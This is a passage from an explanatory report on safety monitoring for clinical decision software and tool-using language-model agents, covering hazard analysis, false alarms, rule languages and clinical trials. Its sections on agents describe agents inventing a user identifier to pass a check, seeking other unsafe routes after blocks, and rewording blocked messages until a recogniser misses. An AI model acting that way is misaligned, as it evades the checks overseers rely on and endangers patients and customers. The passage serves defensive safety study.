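Acting early also helps. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) surveys monitors for robots, including one approach that divides a robot's possible states into safe, warning and catastrophic. An algorithm finds the smallest set of interventions that will bring the robot from each warning state to the nearest safe one. In the clinic, a worsening but still acceptable kidney result could count as a warning state. The smallest useful response might be to give extra fluid and repeat the test, without cancelling anything. In an older design from the same survey, the monitor also checks whether the corrective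 action worked. Likewise, a hospital that switches a patient to drug B should confirm that the patient received it.

If no automatic fallback is good enough, the monitor has to hand the decision to a person. Adelard expects this to be the usual arrangement for AI, since a conventional backup can rarely do the same task. The handover works only if the doctor has enough time and information to decide. An alert at 09:59 about a 10:00 infusion gives the doctor little time or information. The monitor should therefore check the whole plan as soon as the program produces it, then check each action again just before it happens.

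### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can seem accurate even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 drug orders, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly stops only 2 per cent of the safe orders. It therefore raises about 200 false alarms and nine genuine ones, so a doctor would be right to dismiss about 22 of every 23 alarms.

Doctors who tire of such alarms may ignore a real one. Adelard adds that operators may lose confidence in a system if it makes early mistakes on tasks they consider simple.

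Whether the monitor should block an order or merely warn depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm if a dangerous order goes ahead, and *D* the harm of delaying a safe one. If blocking prevents the first harm and always causes the second when the order was safe, it does less harm on average than letting the order through when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

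With nine genuine alarms for every 200 false ones, the monitor should hold a drug only if *H* is more than about 22 times *D*. Kidney failure is probably more than 22 times as bad as starting an infusion two hours late, so the monitor should hold the cisplatin. The same delay to an antibiotic could kill the patient, so in that case the monitor should warn the doctor and offer the substitute.

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the circumstances. In Gleirscher's example of a car airbag, an unnecessary release is worse when someone is driving, because it can distract the driver as well as cause a shock. Failing to release matters only in a collision. A hospital could likewise set a lower alarm threshold for a patient with one kidney.

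Besides leaving out minor hazards, developers can cut false alarms by running a new monitor silently for a few weeks. It records the orders it would have stopped, and a pharmacist reviews the list before any doctor sees an alarm. The developers then revise the rules that would mostly have stopped safe orders. Once the monitor is live, they can use the audit trail to review the alarms that doctors override in the same way.

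A monitor that rarely interrupts its users can lead them to rely on it too much. Adelard lists among the causes of overreliance the assumption that a system has considered all the information available to its user. An oncologist who trusts the monitor may assume that the whole order is safe when it raises no alert, even though it has checked only kidney function and the maximum dose. The screen should therefore list the checks the monitor made and any it could not complete because data were missing.

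## Do these techniques carry over when a learned model makes the decision?

Suppose the hospital replaces the rules in its cisplatin program with a learned model trained on past patients' records. The model takes a patient's weight, kidney results and other data, and produces a dose. The pharmacist who used to read the rules now has only a long list of numbers, none of which stands for a fact such as "gentamicin harms the kidneys".

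Developers also specify a learned model differently. They choose past cases and a measure of success, rather than writing down how the dose should depend on the kidneys, and training searches for numbers that score well. If few of the recorded patients took gentamicin, the model may have learned little about it, and tools for finding gaps in rules won't detect this. Repairs are also less predictable, because retraining can change numbers throughout the model, whereas correcting one written rule leaves the others unchanged. A version that handles gentamicin better may therefore do worse on patients with a single kidney.

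Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in a system, for example that it will fail no more than once in a million uses. Engineers of critical systems therefore also rely on a thorough understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned models at present. They advise trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers do understand.

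Hazard analysis changes the least of the four ingredients, because an overdose of cisplatin damages the kidneys however the program chose the dose. Obligations also carry over, since the developers must still deal with each hazard they find and the nurse must still give the fluid before the infusion. A constraint carries over unchanged if a program can test it against recorded data. For example, the monitor that held Monday's cisplatin order compared the date of the last kidney test with the ward's drug record, and the same check works just as well on a dose from a learned model.

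Only some software engineering techniques carry over to a learned model. The platform still needs version control and test records, but the tools that look for contradictions and gaps in a knowledge base can't be used, because a learned model doesn't have one. Reviewers have to study the training data and the model's behaviour instead.

### A learned policy for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Several research groups have therefore tried to learn a dosing policy from hospital records using reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour the actions that lead to the highest total reward. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) analyses the safety of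 one published model of this kind.

At each step, the model chose one of 25 actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The final reward was 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 15 otherwise. Intermediate rewards were based on organ function and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. None of these rewards depended directly on how abruptly the dose changed.

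Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then applied SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, to the vasopressor treatment. Using the guide word "incorrect", they considered pairs of consecutive doses as well as single doses. Doctors normally change vasopressor doses gradually, because a sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The two doses might each be acceptable on their own, so a monitor that enforced only a maximum dose would not detect the hazard.

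The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, from a kinked drip line to a doctor who accepts bad advice from the model. Five were in the model's design and training. The main safety requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice. Five detailed requirements covered the model's inputs, its rewards, the cost function used in training, the tuning of its settings and the choice of patients.

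Jia and colleagues counted a change in vasopressor dose as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Among 2,160 patients kept out of the training data, doctors had made at least one such change for 60, whereas the model recommended at least one for 756. A likely reason is that such models consider only the patient's current state when they recommend a dose, as Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020) point out in an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

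The researchers made two changes. They gave the model an extra input, the relative change from the patient's previous dose. They also added a penalty to the cost function, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

*λ* × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0)

Here *V* is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and *λ*, which the developers choose, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess above that.

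| Source of the doses | Patients with a sudden change | Share of 2,160 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The modification removed 77.5 per cent of the cases. Jia and colleagues judge that the new model meets the main requirement, but that judgement is generous, because the model's rate is still nearly three times the doctors' and the requirement does not define "close" numerically.

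The penalty discourages sudden changes but doesn't rule them out, so the hospital would still need a monitor to catch any that remain. The monitor would be more useful after retraining because it would raise alarms for 170 patients instead of 756, and doctors would be less likely to tire of the alarms.

The threshold also misses jumps just below it. The typical doses at the model's five vasopressor levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between the lowest and highest levels exceeds 0.75. A jump from the second level to the highest is 0.746, so it incurs no penalty and is not counted. Training could have replaced some of the forbidden jumps with these slightly smaller ones, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

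Jia and colleagues also checked whether the modified model relied on sensible information, by training simpler models to imitate it and the doctors. A standard organ failure score mattered most in both cases. This is reassuring about the decision to give a vasopressor at all, but the simpler models did not predict dose size, so they provide little evidence about sudden changes in dose.

The model was not used to treat any patient. In the proposed workflow, doctors write down their own recommendation before they see the model's, then make the final decision. A later trial could therefore measure how often doctors change their minds after seeing the model's recommendation, including when their first recommendation was right.

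### From a safety requirement to training data

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives developers a more general way to connect a hazard to a model's training. The university's *Rewards and reprimands* describes the use of AMLAS on the AI Clinician, another learned system for treating sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for the same system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

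McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, set out the structure of the safety argument for a model built for one purpose. Applied to vasopressor doses, it would run roughly as follows:

1. *Requirements.* The developers turn the system's safety requirement into something they can measure in the model, such as the share of patients with a sudden change. They also set requirements for robustness, for example when a blood result is slightly wrong.
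2. *Data.* They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements. If nearly all the records come from patients on low doses, the model has little basis for advising on high ones.
3. *Training.* They justify the type of model and its settings, and test it on data set aside for development.
4. *Verification.* They check each safety requirement again, independently of the people and data involved in development.
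5. *Deployment.* They check that the model still meets the requirements once it is part of the hospital's system.

A reviewer who doubts the dosing limit can trace it from the original hazard to the patients in the training data and the test results. If the hospital retrains the model, the hazard and the requirement can stay the same, but the developers have to repeat the data, training and verification work. This takes more work than rerunning a few standard cases after editing a rule.

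The sepsis study does not complete the fourth step. The researchers found the sudden changes in 2,160 test patients, modified the model in response, and measured the improvement on the same patients. Testing the modified model on new patients would have given stronger evidence that the repair works in general.

### Hazard analysis for agents that use tools

A monitor can check a recommended dose by comparing it with a limit. Language-model agents are harder to check because they act through tools such as email, calendars and databases, and can combine them in ways nobody planned.

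*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has tools to list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. The harm comes from how the agent combines the tools, each of which works correctly.

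To find such hazards in advance, Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA. They list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then treat the loss of each value as a possible harm. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value prompt notice of changes. The analysis leads to two specifications:

- All details of an event are private to the people attending it, and an email must not contain anything private from its recipient unless the user has confirmed that it may.
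- Every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each person attending.

The first is a constraint and the second is an obligation. A component outside the agent checks each tool call before it runs. Depending on the policy, it can block the call, require another call to follow, allow the call without asking the user, or ask the user to confirm.

These measures can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid the agent from sending any email after it has listed the calendar's events, so that no private details can leak. But the agent may have to list the events to find a scheduling clash, and it has to notify everyone after moving the meeting. It could not then obey the ban and also notify everyone, unless a separate program sent a standard notice on its behalf.

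Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no policies, but found none once the policies were added. The agent could still move an event and notify people, so the policies are compatible with useful work in a simplified model. The researchers had not yet built the component that would enforce the policies on a real agent.

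They also restrict the method to agents with a narrow task, because developers can hardly state precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Tetteh and colleagues work on a similarly narrow system, their own hazard analysis tool. They link the principles they derived from STPA to the places in the tool's code that enforce them.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a language for writing such rules and report tests on working agents. A rule for the cisplatin clinic might look like this:

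```
rule @hold_cisplatin
trigger
  order_cisplatin
check
  kidney_drug_since_last_test
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule, in this case an attempt to order cisplatin. The *check* is a condition that a small program evaluates as true or false. If the condition is true, AgentSpec applies the *enforcement*, which here means asking a person whether to proceed. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

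Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs code, and received 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. The second controls a robot arm, and received 250 dangerous household tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, along with safe versions. The third drives a simulated car through eight situations in which it had previously broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey.

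| Agent | Unsafe actions prevented | Cost to safe work |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Over 90% of risky programs detected | 58 of 333 flagged programs judged harmless |
| Robot arm | All, in ten categories of hazard | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Car | All, in eight situations | Not reported |

The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 per cent. In two of the 25 categories, the researchers found that the agent had not followed the risky instruction, so there was no danger to detect. Without those programs, the share flagged is about 91 per cent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run, so about one warning in six was unnecessary.

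Evaluating the conditions added little delay. It took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. If a rule waits for a person, the delay also includes that person's response time.

One rule prevented 96 of the robot's dangerous tasks by allowing it to pour liquids only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. This is a generic safety rule, like those from the cancer protocols, but it blocks the action when nobody has recorded whether an object is safe, whereas the gentamicin constraint would allow a drug that nobody had recorded as harmful.

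Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the same test collections. The results therefore show that rules can stop dangers someone has already described, but give little evidence about new ones. A related difficulty arises in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which compares agents with and without fixed rules on their tool calls. The rules reject every call that violates them, so the protected agents have zero violations by construction. The researchers use the same rules to count violations in the unprotected agents, so if they had encoded a requirement wrongly, neither the blocking nor the counting would reveal it.

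### After the agent is stopped

Blocking a dangerous action can leave the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested agents on customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Checks on the agents' actions intercepted up to 94 per cent of those that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks. After a block, they recovered in at most 21 per cent of cases, and almost never in the more complicated retail tasks.

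In many of the unsafe successes, the agent got past the customer identification step by inventing a user identifier. The check confirmed that the agent had supplied an identifier but not that it belonged to the customer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that agents found other unsafe routes after the checks blocked a direct one. Both models in the experiment were small, so the leading models of 2026 may recover much more often. A hospital should still test what its agent does after a refusal. An agent that cannot order gentamicin should request the approved substitute, not enter gentamicin under another patient's name.

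Checks can also help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a forbidden change to a database can spoil a task without the agent noticing. Blocking the change gives the agent a chance to correct itself. But this helps only when a program can tell from the state of the system whether a change breaks a policy, and when the tool would otherwise have accepted the change.

False alarms remain a problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded runs but raised an alarm in 29.3 per cent of harmless ones.

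### Who recognises patient data?

The cisplatin rule is easy to enforce because the hospital's database records each drug and the time of each kidney test. A rule such as "never send patient data outside the hospital" is harder to enforce, because a program has to recognise that "the lady in bed four is losing her hearing on the new drug" is patient data before it can block the email. No simple list of forbidden words will cover such sentences, so developers usually use another learned model, and enforcing the strict rule then depends on a model that makes mistakes.

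Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty in self-driving cars. A conventional program can calculate a safe distance from the car in front, but only after a learned model has detected that car.

*AgentTrust* (2026) measures the error rates of several ways of recognising unsafe actions by software agents. Fifty handwritten patterns never flagged a safe action but missed 88.4 per cent of the actions that should have been blocked. The paper's own tool, which combines many more rules with analysis of action sequences, missed 5.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent, with a typical delay of 1.72 milliseconds. A general-purpose language model used as the judge wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent and took 1.35 seconds.

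These figures do not come from patient data, but they can illustrate what is at stake. Suppose a hospital's agent tries to send 10,000 messages outside in a year, of which 200 contain patient data:

| Recogniser | Share missed | Messages leaked | Safe messages stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten patterns | 88.4% | 177 | 0 |
| AgentTrust | 5.4% | 11 | 225 |

The rule contains the word "never", but even with the better recogniser it allows 11 leaks a year. The leak rate is the rate of attempted leaks multiplied by the recogniser's miss rate. If the hospital could accept one leak in a million messages and the recogniser misses 5.4 per cent, the agent can attempt a leak at most about once in 54,000 messages, but in the example it attempts one in every 50.

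Repeated attempts make this worse. If an agent keeps rewording a blocked message, and the recogniser has an independent 5.4 per cent chance of missing each version, the data will more likely than not get out within 13 attempts. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, but an agent that keeps looking for a way round the rule, or an attacker directing it, needs only one miss.

Moving the check outside the agent does not remove the problem if the check is itself a learned model. *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026) reported tests in which an agent faced tasks designed to make it break a policy. Claude Sonnet 5 broke the policy in 98.5 per cent of these cases when it was not told the policy, and in 14.77 per cent when the policy was in its instructions. A separate model trained as a guard reduced this to 8.22 per cent, which is a worthwhile improvement but still about one case in 12.

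The best remedy, where possible, is to remove the need to recognise anything. In the calendar example, Doshi and colleagues make every detail of an event private to those attending, so no program has to work out whether "treatment appointment" is sensitive. More generally, they propose that each tool label the data it supplies. A hospital database could label everything it returns as private, and the checking program would block any tool that sends private data outside, whatever the data contained.

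This makes the rule much stricter. Anything the agent derives from private data inherits the label, so once it has read a patient's record, it may be unable to send even a harmless message to a supplier without asking someone. The labels can also be missing or wrong. If a doctor types a patient's history into the conversation, it has no label from a database. Doshi and colleagues allow an "unsure" label, which makes the program ask the user, but a person or program must still decide when to apply it.

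The cisplatin monitor can also depend on a learned recogniser. Suppose ward doctors record gentamicin only in free text, and a language model extracts the drugs from their notes. If the model misses "gent 80mg" on Saturday, the monitor will find no kidney-damaging drug and release the cisplatin order on Monday. A coded drug record would make the constraint far more reliable than a better language model would.

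### Letting a language model write the rules

Hospitals have thousands of pages of guidelines, and turning them into rules by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o1 model could write the rules for their three agents. They gave the model a description of each agent and its tools, a few sample rules, and the risk or guideline to encode. For the code and robot agents, they also supplied a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest.

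The rules for the code agent caught 87.26 per cent of the 675 unseen cases and missed about 86. Some rules were too closely tied to the examples. For instance, a rule to protect important system files might cover only the files named in the examples.

For the car, three of the eight situations still ended in a violation. In one, the guideline limited speed to 30 kilometres an hour in fog or rain, but the model's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane.

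The robot results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues give two figures that cannot both be the share of dangerous tasks stopped. They report that the rules stopped 95.56 per cent of the risky cases, which would leave ten missed out of 225. But they also call 95.56 per cent the *precision*, which normally means the share of alarms that are genuine, and give a *recall* of 70.96 per cent. Recall normally means the share of dangers caught, so by that definition the rules missed 29 per cent.

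The model was given a guideline against pouring liquids where this would be unsafe, but it banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Another rule failed to classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

The o1 model dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors. But the guidelines in the test were easy compared with a long cancer protocol that has exceptions for particular patients. The test did not measure the error rate on clinical guidelines, and a low rate on household rules would not justify assuming a low rate on clinical ones.

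Researchers have also begun to automate the checking. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls and verifies those checks before the agent runs. Verification can show that a check satisfies a formal statement, but someone must still decide whether the statement captures what the policy means. Asking a second language model takes little effort, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that such help lacks formal soundness.

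A written rule is easy to inspect, even if a language model wrote it. A pharmacist could notice in seconds that a rule forbids every antibiotic, and the older tools for finding contradictions and gaps still work. Using a language model to draft rules that people then review is therefore much safer than using it to decide each case directly.

### Layers of protection

Developers often call all these measures "guardrails". The term can mislead, because a roadside guardrail is continuous and will hold most cars that hit it, while a learned recogniser has gaps in unknown places. It also draws attention to the last defence before an accident and away from whether the system could be designed to avoid the hazard.

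McDermid and colleagues, who work at York, recommend the older engineering ideas of *layers of protection* and a *hierarchy of controls*, so that safety never depends on a single measure. In its usual form, the hierarchy puts removing a hazard first, physical or technical barriers next, and instructions to people last. For an agent that handles hospital correspondence, the layers might be:

1. Remove the danger where possible. An agent that orders supplies does not need access to patient records.
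2. Block dangerous combinations by fixed rules. An agent that has read a patient's record cannot use the tool for external email.
3. Use a learned recogniser for data that carry no label, such as a history typed by a doctor.
4. Ask a person to approve the few messages that remain doubtful.
5. Keep a record of every message, so that the hospital can find a leak and limit the damage.

Adding a second learned recogniser may help less than it seems to, because the two can fail together, just as a program and its monitor can. McDermid and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that two versions of one model adapted for different jobs may have them too. They have the same doubt about proposals to use one AI system to check that another is safe.

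Bloomfield and Rushby allow a learned model to act as the first guard, but want simpler or different systems to guard it in turn. The last of these should be a conventional component that engineers can verify. For the cisplatin dose, it could be a fixed maximum in the infusion pump. This limit would not detect a dose slightly too high for one patient's kidneys, but it would still work if every learned model in the chain had made the same mistake.

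## How have such systems done in use, and who is required to build them this way?

Fox's group tested several of its systems with practising clinicians. In two of the experiments, both on cancer, the clinicians made far fewer errors with the system than without it. But the patients were simulated, and some trials in working surgeries and call centres have been less encouraging.

### Leukaemia doses

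During one phase of treatment for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, doctors adjust a child's chemotherapy dose every week. The right dose depends on current and earlier blood counts, so a doctor who is inexperienced or lacks the earlier results may choose badly. LISA, a web-based system, makes the counts available at different hospitals and helps doctors work out the dose.

Bury, Hurt and colleagues (2005), in *LISA*, asked 36 clinicians to choose doses for eight simulated cases each, four with the LISA system and four without. The clinicians got 54 of 144 prescriptions wrong without LISA and none of 144 wrong with it. A difference in skill between groups could not explain this result, because the same clinicians worked both ways.

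The researchers counted deliberate departures from the protocol separately. Clinicians overrode it seven times with LISA and six times without. The system seems to have removed mistakes without making doctors less willing to override the protocol, which is how an overridable constraint should work. With so few overrides, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

The true error rate could be above zero even after a run of 144 prescriptions without an error. If the rate were 2 per cent and errors were independent, such a run would still happen about one time in 18. At that rate, a child whose doctors review the dose weekly would get about one wrong dose a year.

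It is also unclear which part of LISA helped. The clinicians without it worked from paper records and written guidance, so LISA gave its users better access to the blood counts as well as help with the dose. A well-designed screen without decision rules might have produced some of the improvement.

LISA saved time for novices but slowed the experts down. Of the 36 clinicians, 35 said they would be likely to use it. That is encouraging, but experts in a busy clinic may not do what they said they would in a questionnaire.

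### Suspected breast cancer

The second experiment covered a series of connected decisions. At a British triple assessment clinic, staff examine a woman with a suspicious symptom, take images and, if necessary, remove cells or tissue for testing, all in one session. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, describe a system called TADS, written in PROforma, that advises on four decisions:

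- how high the patient's genetic risk is
- whether to order a mammogram, an ultrasound scan, both or neither
- which kind of biopsy to do
- whether to discharge the patient, refer her or keep her under surveillance.

TADS marks each recommended option with a green tick and each rejected one with a red cross. It lists the reasons for and against each option, with links to the evidence. The clinician can always choose differently.

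The researchers wrote 15 cases based on real patients at Guy's Hospital in London and divided them into three sets of five. Each of 24 breast clinicians worked through one set with the advice on and another with it off. With the advice off, the screen still showed the patient's data and the list of options, so this comparison isolates the effect of the advice better than the LISA experiment does. Each mode produced 120 "patient journeys" of four decisions.

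A panel of four consultants had decided the right answers. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with these and counted the deviations:

| Patient journeys with | Advice off | Advice on |
|---|---|---|
| Any deviation | 60 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| A potentially critical deviation | 16 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| A potentially critical deviation after which the patient went home | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

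Most of the deviations were minor, such as sending a low-risk patient to a geneticist. The potentially critical ones included failing to do a biopsy when the clinician could feel a lump but the images looked normal. Patkar and colleagues treated the last row separately because other team members are unlikely to notice the mistake once a patient has been discharged.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers defined an error. The panel that set the right answers had also reviewed the knowledge base, and TADS agreed with the panel on every decision in all 15 cases, so a clinician who clicked on every green tick would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore measures how much correct advice improves decisions, but not what clinicians do when the advice is wrong.

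Suppose that whenever TADS is wrong, its advice is potentially critical and clinicians follow it nine times in ten. It would then have to be wrong in roughly one journey in seven before it caused as many potentially critical deviations as it prevented. A carefully reviewed system should be wrong much less often, so it should still prevent more of these deviations than it causes. But this rough calculation uses the unaided error rate from the experiment, which may be higher than the rate in a real clinic. The experiment's cases were deliberately more varied than an ordinary clinic's, and the clinicians took an average of 37 minutes over ten patients.

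Patkar and colleagues call their findings indicative until someone completes a full randomised trial. They point out that the clinicians without advice had the relevant data laid out for them and had to make every decision, which probably made them more careful than usual. That would make the measured benefit of the advice smaller than its benefit in ordinary practice.

Both experiments compare the quality of decisions made with a whole system against those made with no system, or with the same screens without the advice. A developer therefore cannot tell from them whether the hazard analysis or the safety constraints made any difference.

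Researchers could test the safety techniques by adapting an experiment on prescribing in Oxfordshire, in which general practitioners prescribed for simulated cases using an alphabetical list of drugs, a list of preferred drugs, or the preferred list with explanations. They could give clinicians the cisplatin program without its constraints, then with them, and include some cases in which the program's first recommendation is dangerous.

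### What happened in working practices

Clinicians in an experiment have to look at a system's advice, but busy doctors in everyday practice can ignore it. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes COGENT, a trial in the north of England that tested computerised guidelines for asthma and angina in general practice. Researchers randomised whole practices, collected data from electronic and paper records, and sent patients questionnaires before the system was introduced and about a year afterwards. The system had no significant effect on consultation rates, treatment (including prescribing) or patients' quality of life.

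Doctors hardly used it, which alone could explain the result, even if the advice was excellent. If a system cuts errors from 50 per cent of consultations to 13 per cent, as TADS did in its experiment, but doctors open it in only one consultation in ten, the overall rate falls to about 46 per cent. A trial could easily miss such a small change.

Low use can't explain every disappointing result. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) reports that ambulance call operators fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests. A Danish company trained a model to listen to emergency calls and alert the operator. In a study of past calls, the model recognised more arrests than the operators did, and faster. It beat them again in a later trial on live calls, but operators who received its alerts did not do significantly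 better than those without them.

The trial did not investigate why. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the model may have raised so many false alarms that operators lost confidence in it, or that the Danish operators were already too good to improve much. Either way, testing the model alone would have given a misleading idea of how much it would help patients. Two of the authors worked for the company that sells the system, but they had no reason to publicise this result unless they believed it.

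*Application of biomedical informatics to chronic pediatric diseases*, a systematic review, reports that ordering errors in children's chemotherapy fell significantly at an academic medical centre after it introduced electronic ordering. The study ran from 2001 to 2004 and compared real orders from before and after the change. This design is weaker than a randomised trial, because the hospital might also have trained its staff or changed its protocols in those years.

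Fox and colleagues used an earlier review of 100 trials to compare different types of decision support. Their selective classification covers 94 systems:

| Type of support | Systems | With significant benefit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, alerts and reminders | 41 | 30 | 73% |
| Modelling and prediction | 35 | 24 | 69% |
| Finding relevant information | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Setting out and making decisions | 7 | 2 | 29% |
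| Complex care by several specialties | 0 | 0 | – |

The success rate falls as the systems become more ambitious. Fox and colleagues infer that developers were still learning how to build the harder kinds. That is plausible, but seven systems are too few to establish a rate, and the table counts significant results without giving the size of the benefits. It also contains no trials of systems that support long treatment plans, which is the kind the cisplatin patient needs.

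### Alerts that arrive too late

Simple alerts have the best record in that table, but doctors often complain about them. Pulse, a magazine for British general practitioners, reported a study in which University of Edinburgh researchers filmed eight GPs over 112 consultations. The doctors issued 132 prescriptions, and their software produced 117 alerts. The researchers suggested that doctors may ignore drug safety alerts partly because the software tends to display them at the very end of prescribing.

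By that stage, the clinician has chosen a drug and may already have explained it to the patient, so accepting the alert means starting again. A program that has the cisplatin on record could instead put the kidney-safe antibiotic at the top of the list when the clinician first looks for one. The final check would still be necessary, but it would seldom have to interrupt anyone. TADS worked this way, showing its ticks and crosses while the clinician was choosing.

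The study covered only eight doctors and two brands of software. But its finding fits a larger analysis that Pulse mentions, funded by the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. That analysis found errors in one in 20 GP prescriptions and attributed some to alert fatigue during consultations.

Software can also fail by not giving a warning when it should. Fernando, Savelyich and colleagues (2004), in *Prescribing safety features of general practice computer systems*, noted that more than 90 per cent of British general practices regularly used computers for clinical care. Most GPs found warnings about drug interactions useful, but developers and researchers had paid relatively little attention to other safety features, such as warnings that a drug is unsuitable for a patient's existing condition. A program that checks only for interactions might warn against prescribing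 gentamicin with cisplatin, yet give no warning when gentamicin is prescribed to a patient with failing kidneys who takes no other drugs. A GP who is used to seeing alerts might assume that the program had checked for both problems.

### Why suppliers left safety management out

By 2010, OpenClinical, an information service set up by Fox's group, listed 280 suppliers of decision support, and Fox and colleagues thought the list incomplete. Arezzo, a commercial version of PROforma, was used in an advice service for patients at NHS Direct, the British telephone health line, and in a national programme then under way in New Zealand. Even so, the technology had spread more slowly than its inventors expected. They blamed this partly on the difficulty of connecting it to existing standards and of capturing medical knowledge in a form that others could check and reuse.

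The safety techniques spread even more slowly. In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Fox said that attempts to build active safety management into commercial systems had not achieved the "traction" they needed. He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care, as makers of drugs and medical equipment must, but he now called that assumption naive.

His explanation is that suppliers concentrated on winning and keeping customers. Demonstrating that a product is safe costs money, and the tests may also reveal that it doesn't work very well. Software developers were remarkably confident that the worst would not happen, or that somebody else would be responsible if it did. Most researchers regarded safety as irrelevant to the interesting scientific questions, or as science fiction.

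The point about testing is persuasive, because a supplier that had paid for a trial like COGENT would have spent a lot of money to learn that its product made no measurable difference. Arezzo's history also fits his account, in that customers were willing to buy the part of the technology that gave advice. But the account is one man's recollection, and he had spent years promoting the techniques that suppliers declined. He offered no survey of suppliers or comparison of costs.

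Another, less discreditable explanation is that Fox's trials demonstrated the value of good advice, but no equivalent trial demonstrated the value of active safety management. A supplier deciding whether to pay for a guardian function could reasonably have asked how many patients it would save, and the experiments did not show this. Regulation would remove this difficulty by requiring the safety work whether or not it helped to sell the product.

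Fox concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation of the sort that governs pharmaceuticals, and that researchers would be wise to lead the discussion if they wanted rules they could accept. The comparison is useful but imperfect because a good knowledge base, unlike a drug, changes after its trials whenever the evidence does. If every correction to a rule needed a new trial, patients would go on receiving advice from the old rule until the trial was over.

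### What British standards require

Standards for health software in England now include part of what Fox wanted. Sujan and colleagues describe two standards from NHS Digital, which was then the technology body of the English health service. DCB 0129 applies to software manufacturers and DCB 0160 to the organisations that put the software into use. In 2022, both required a clinical safety case, which Fox and Thomson had called for in 2003. British regulators had first used safety cases for nuclear power and later for petrochemicals, railways and the armed forces.

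The standards also effectively require a hazard analysis. The argument in a safety case is usually about risk, and the developers must show that they have understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. Their evidence can include hazard analyses, design documents, test results and trials. Sujan and colleagues planned to write a safety case for the cardiac arrest system to examine its possible use by the Welsh ambulance service.

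The developers had trained the system on Danish, Swedish and two varieties of English, and were testing it on British English. In Wales, it would also have to understand calls in Welsh, but there are few recordings of such calls to train it on. Under a risk-based rule, the developers would therefore have to argue, with evidence, that the system could handle a Welsh speaker reporting a cardiac arrest. A test of average accuracy might miss poor performance on Welsh calls because there are so few of them.

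None of this is quite the active safety management that Fox had in mind, in which the running system itself monitors for hazards. The developers of the cisplatin program might address the danger from gentamicin with a run-time monitor, but they could also propose a training course or a line in the manual and argue that this was enough. The patient's protection then depends on whether the reviewer is willing to reject that argument.

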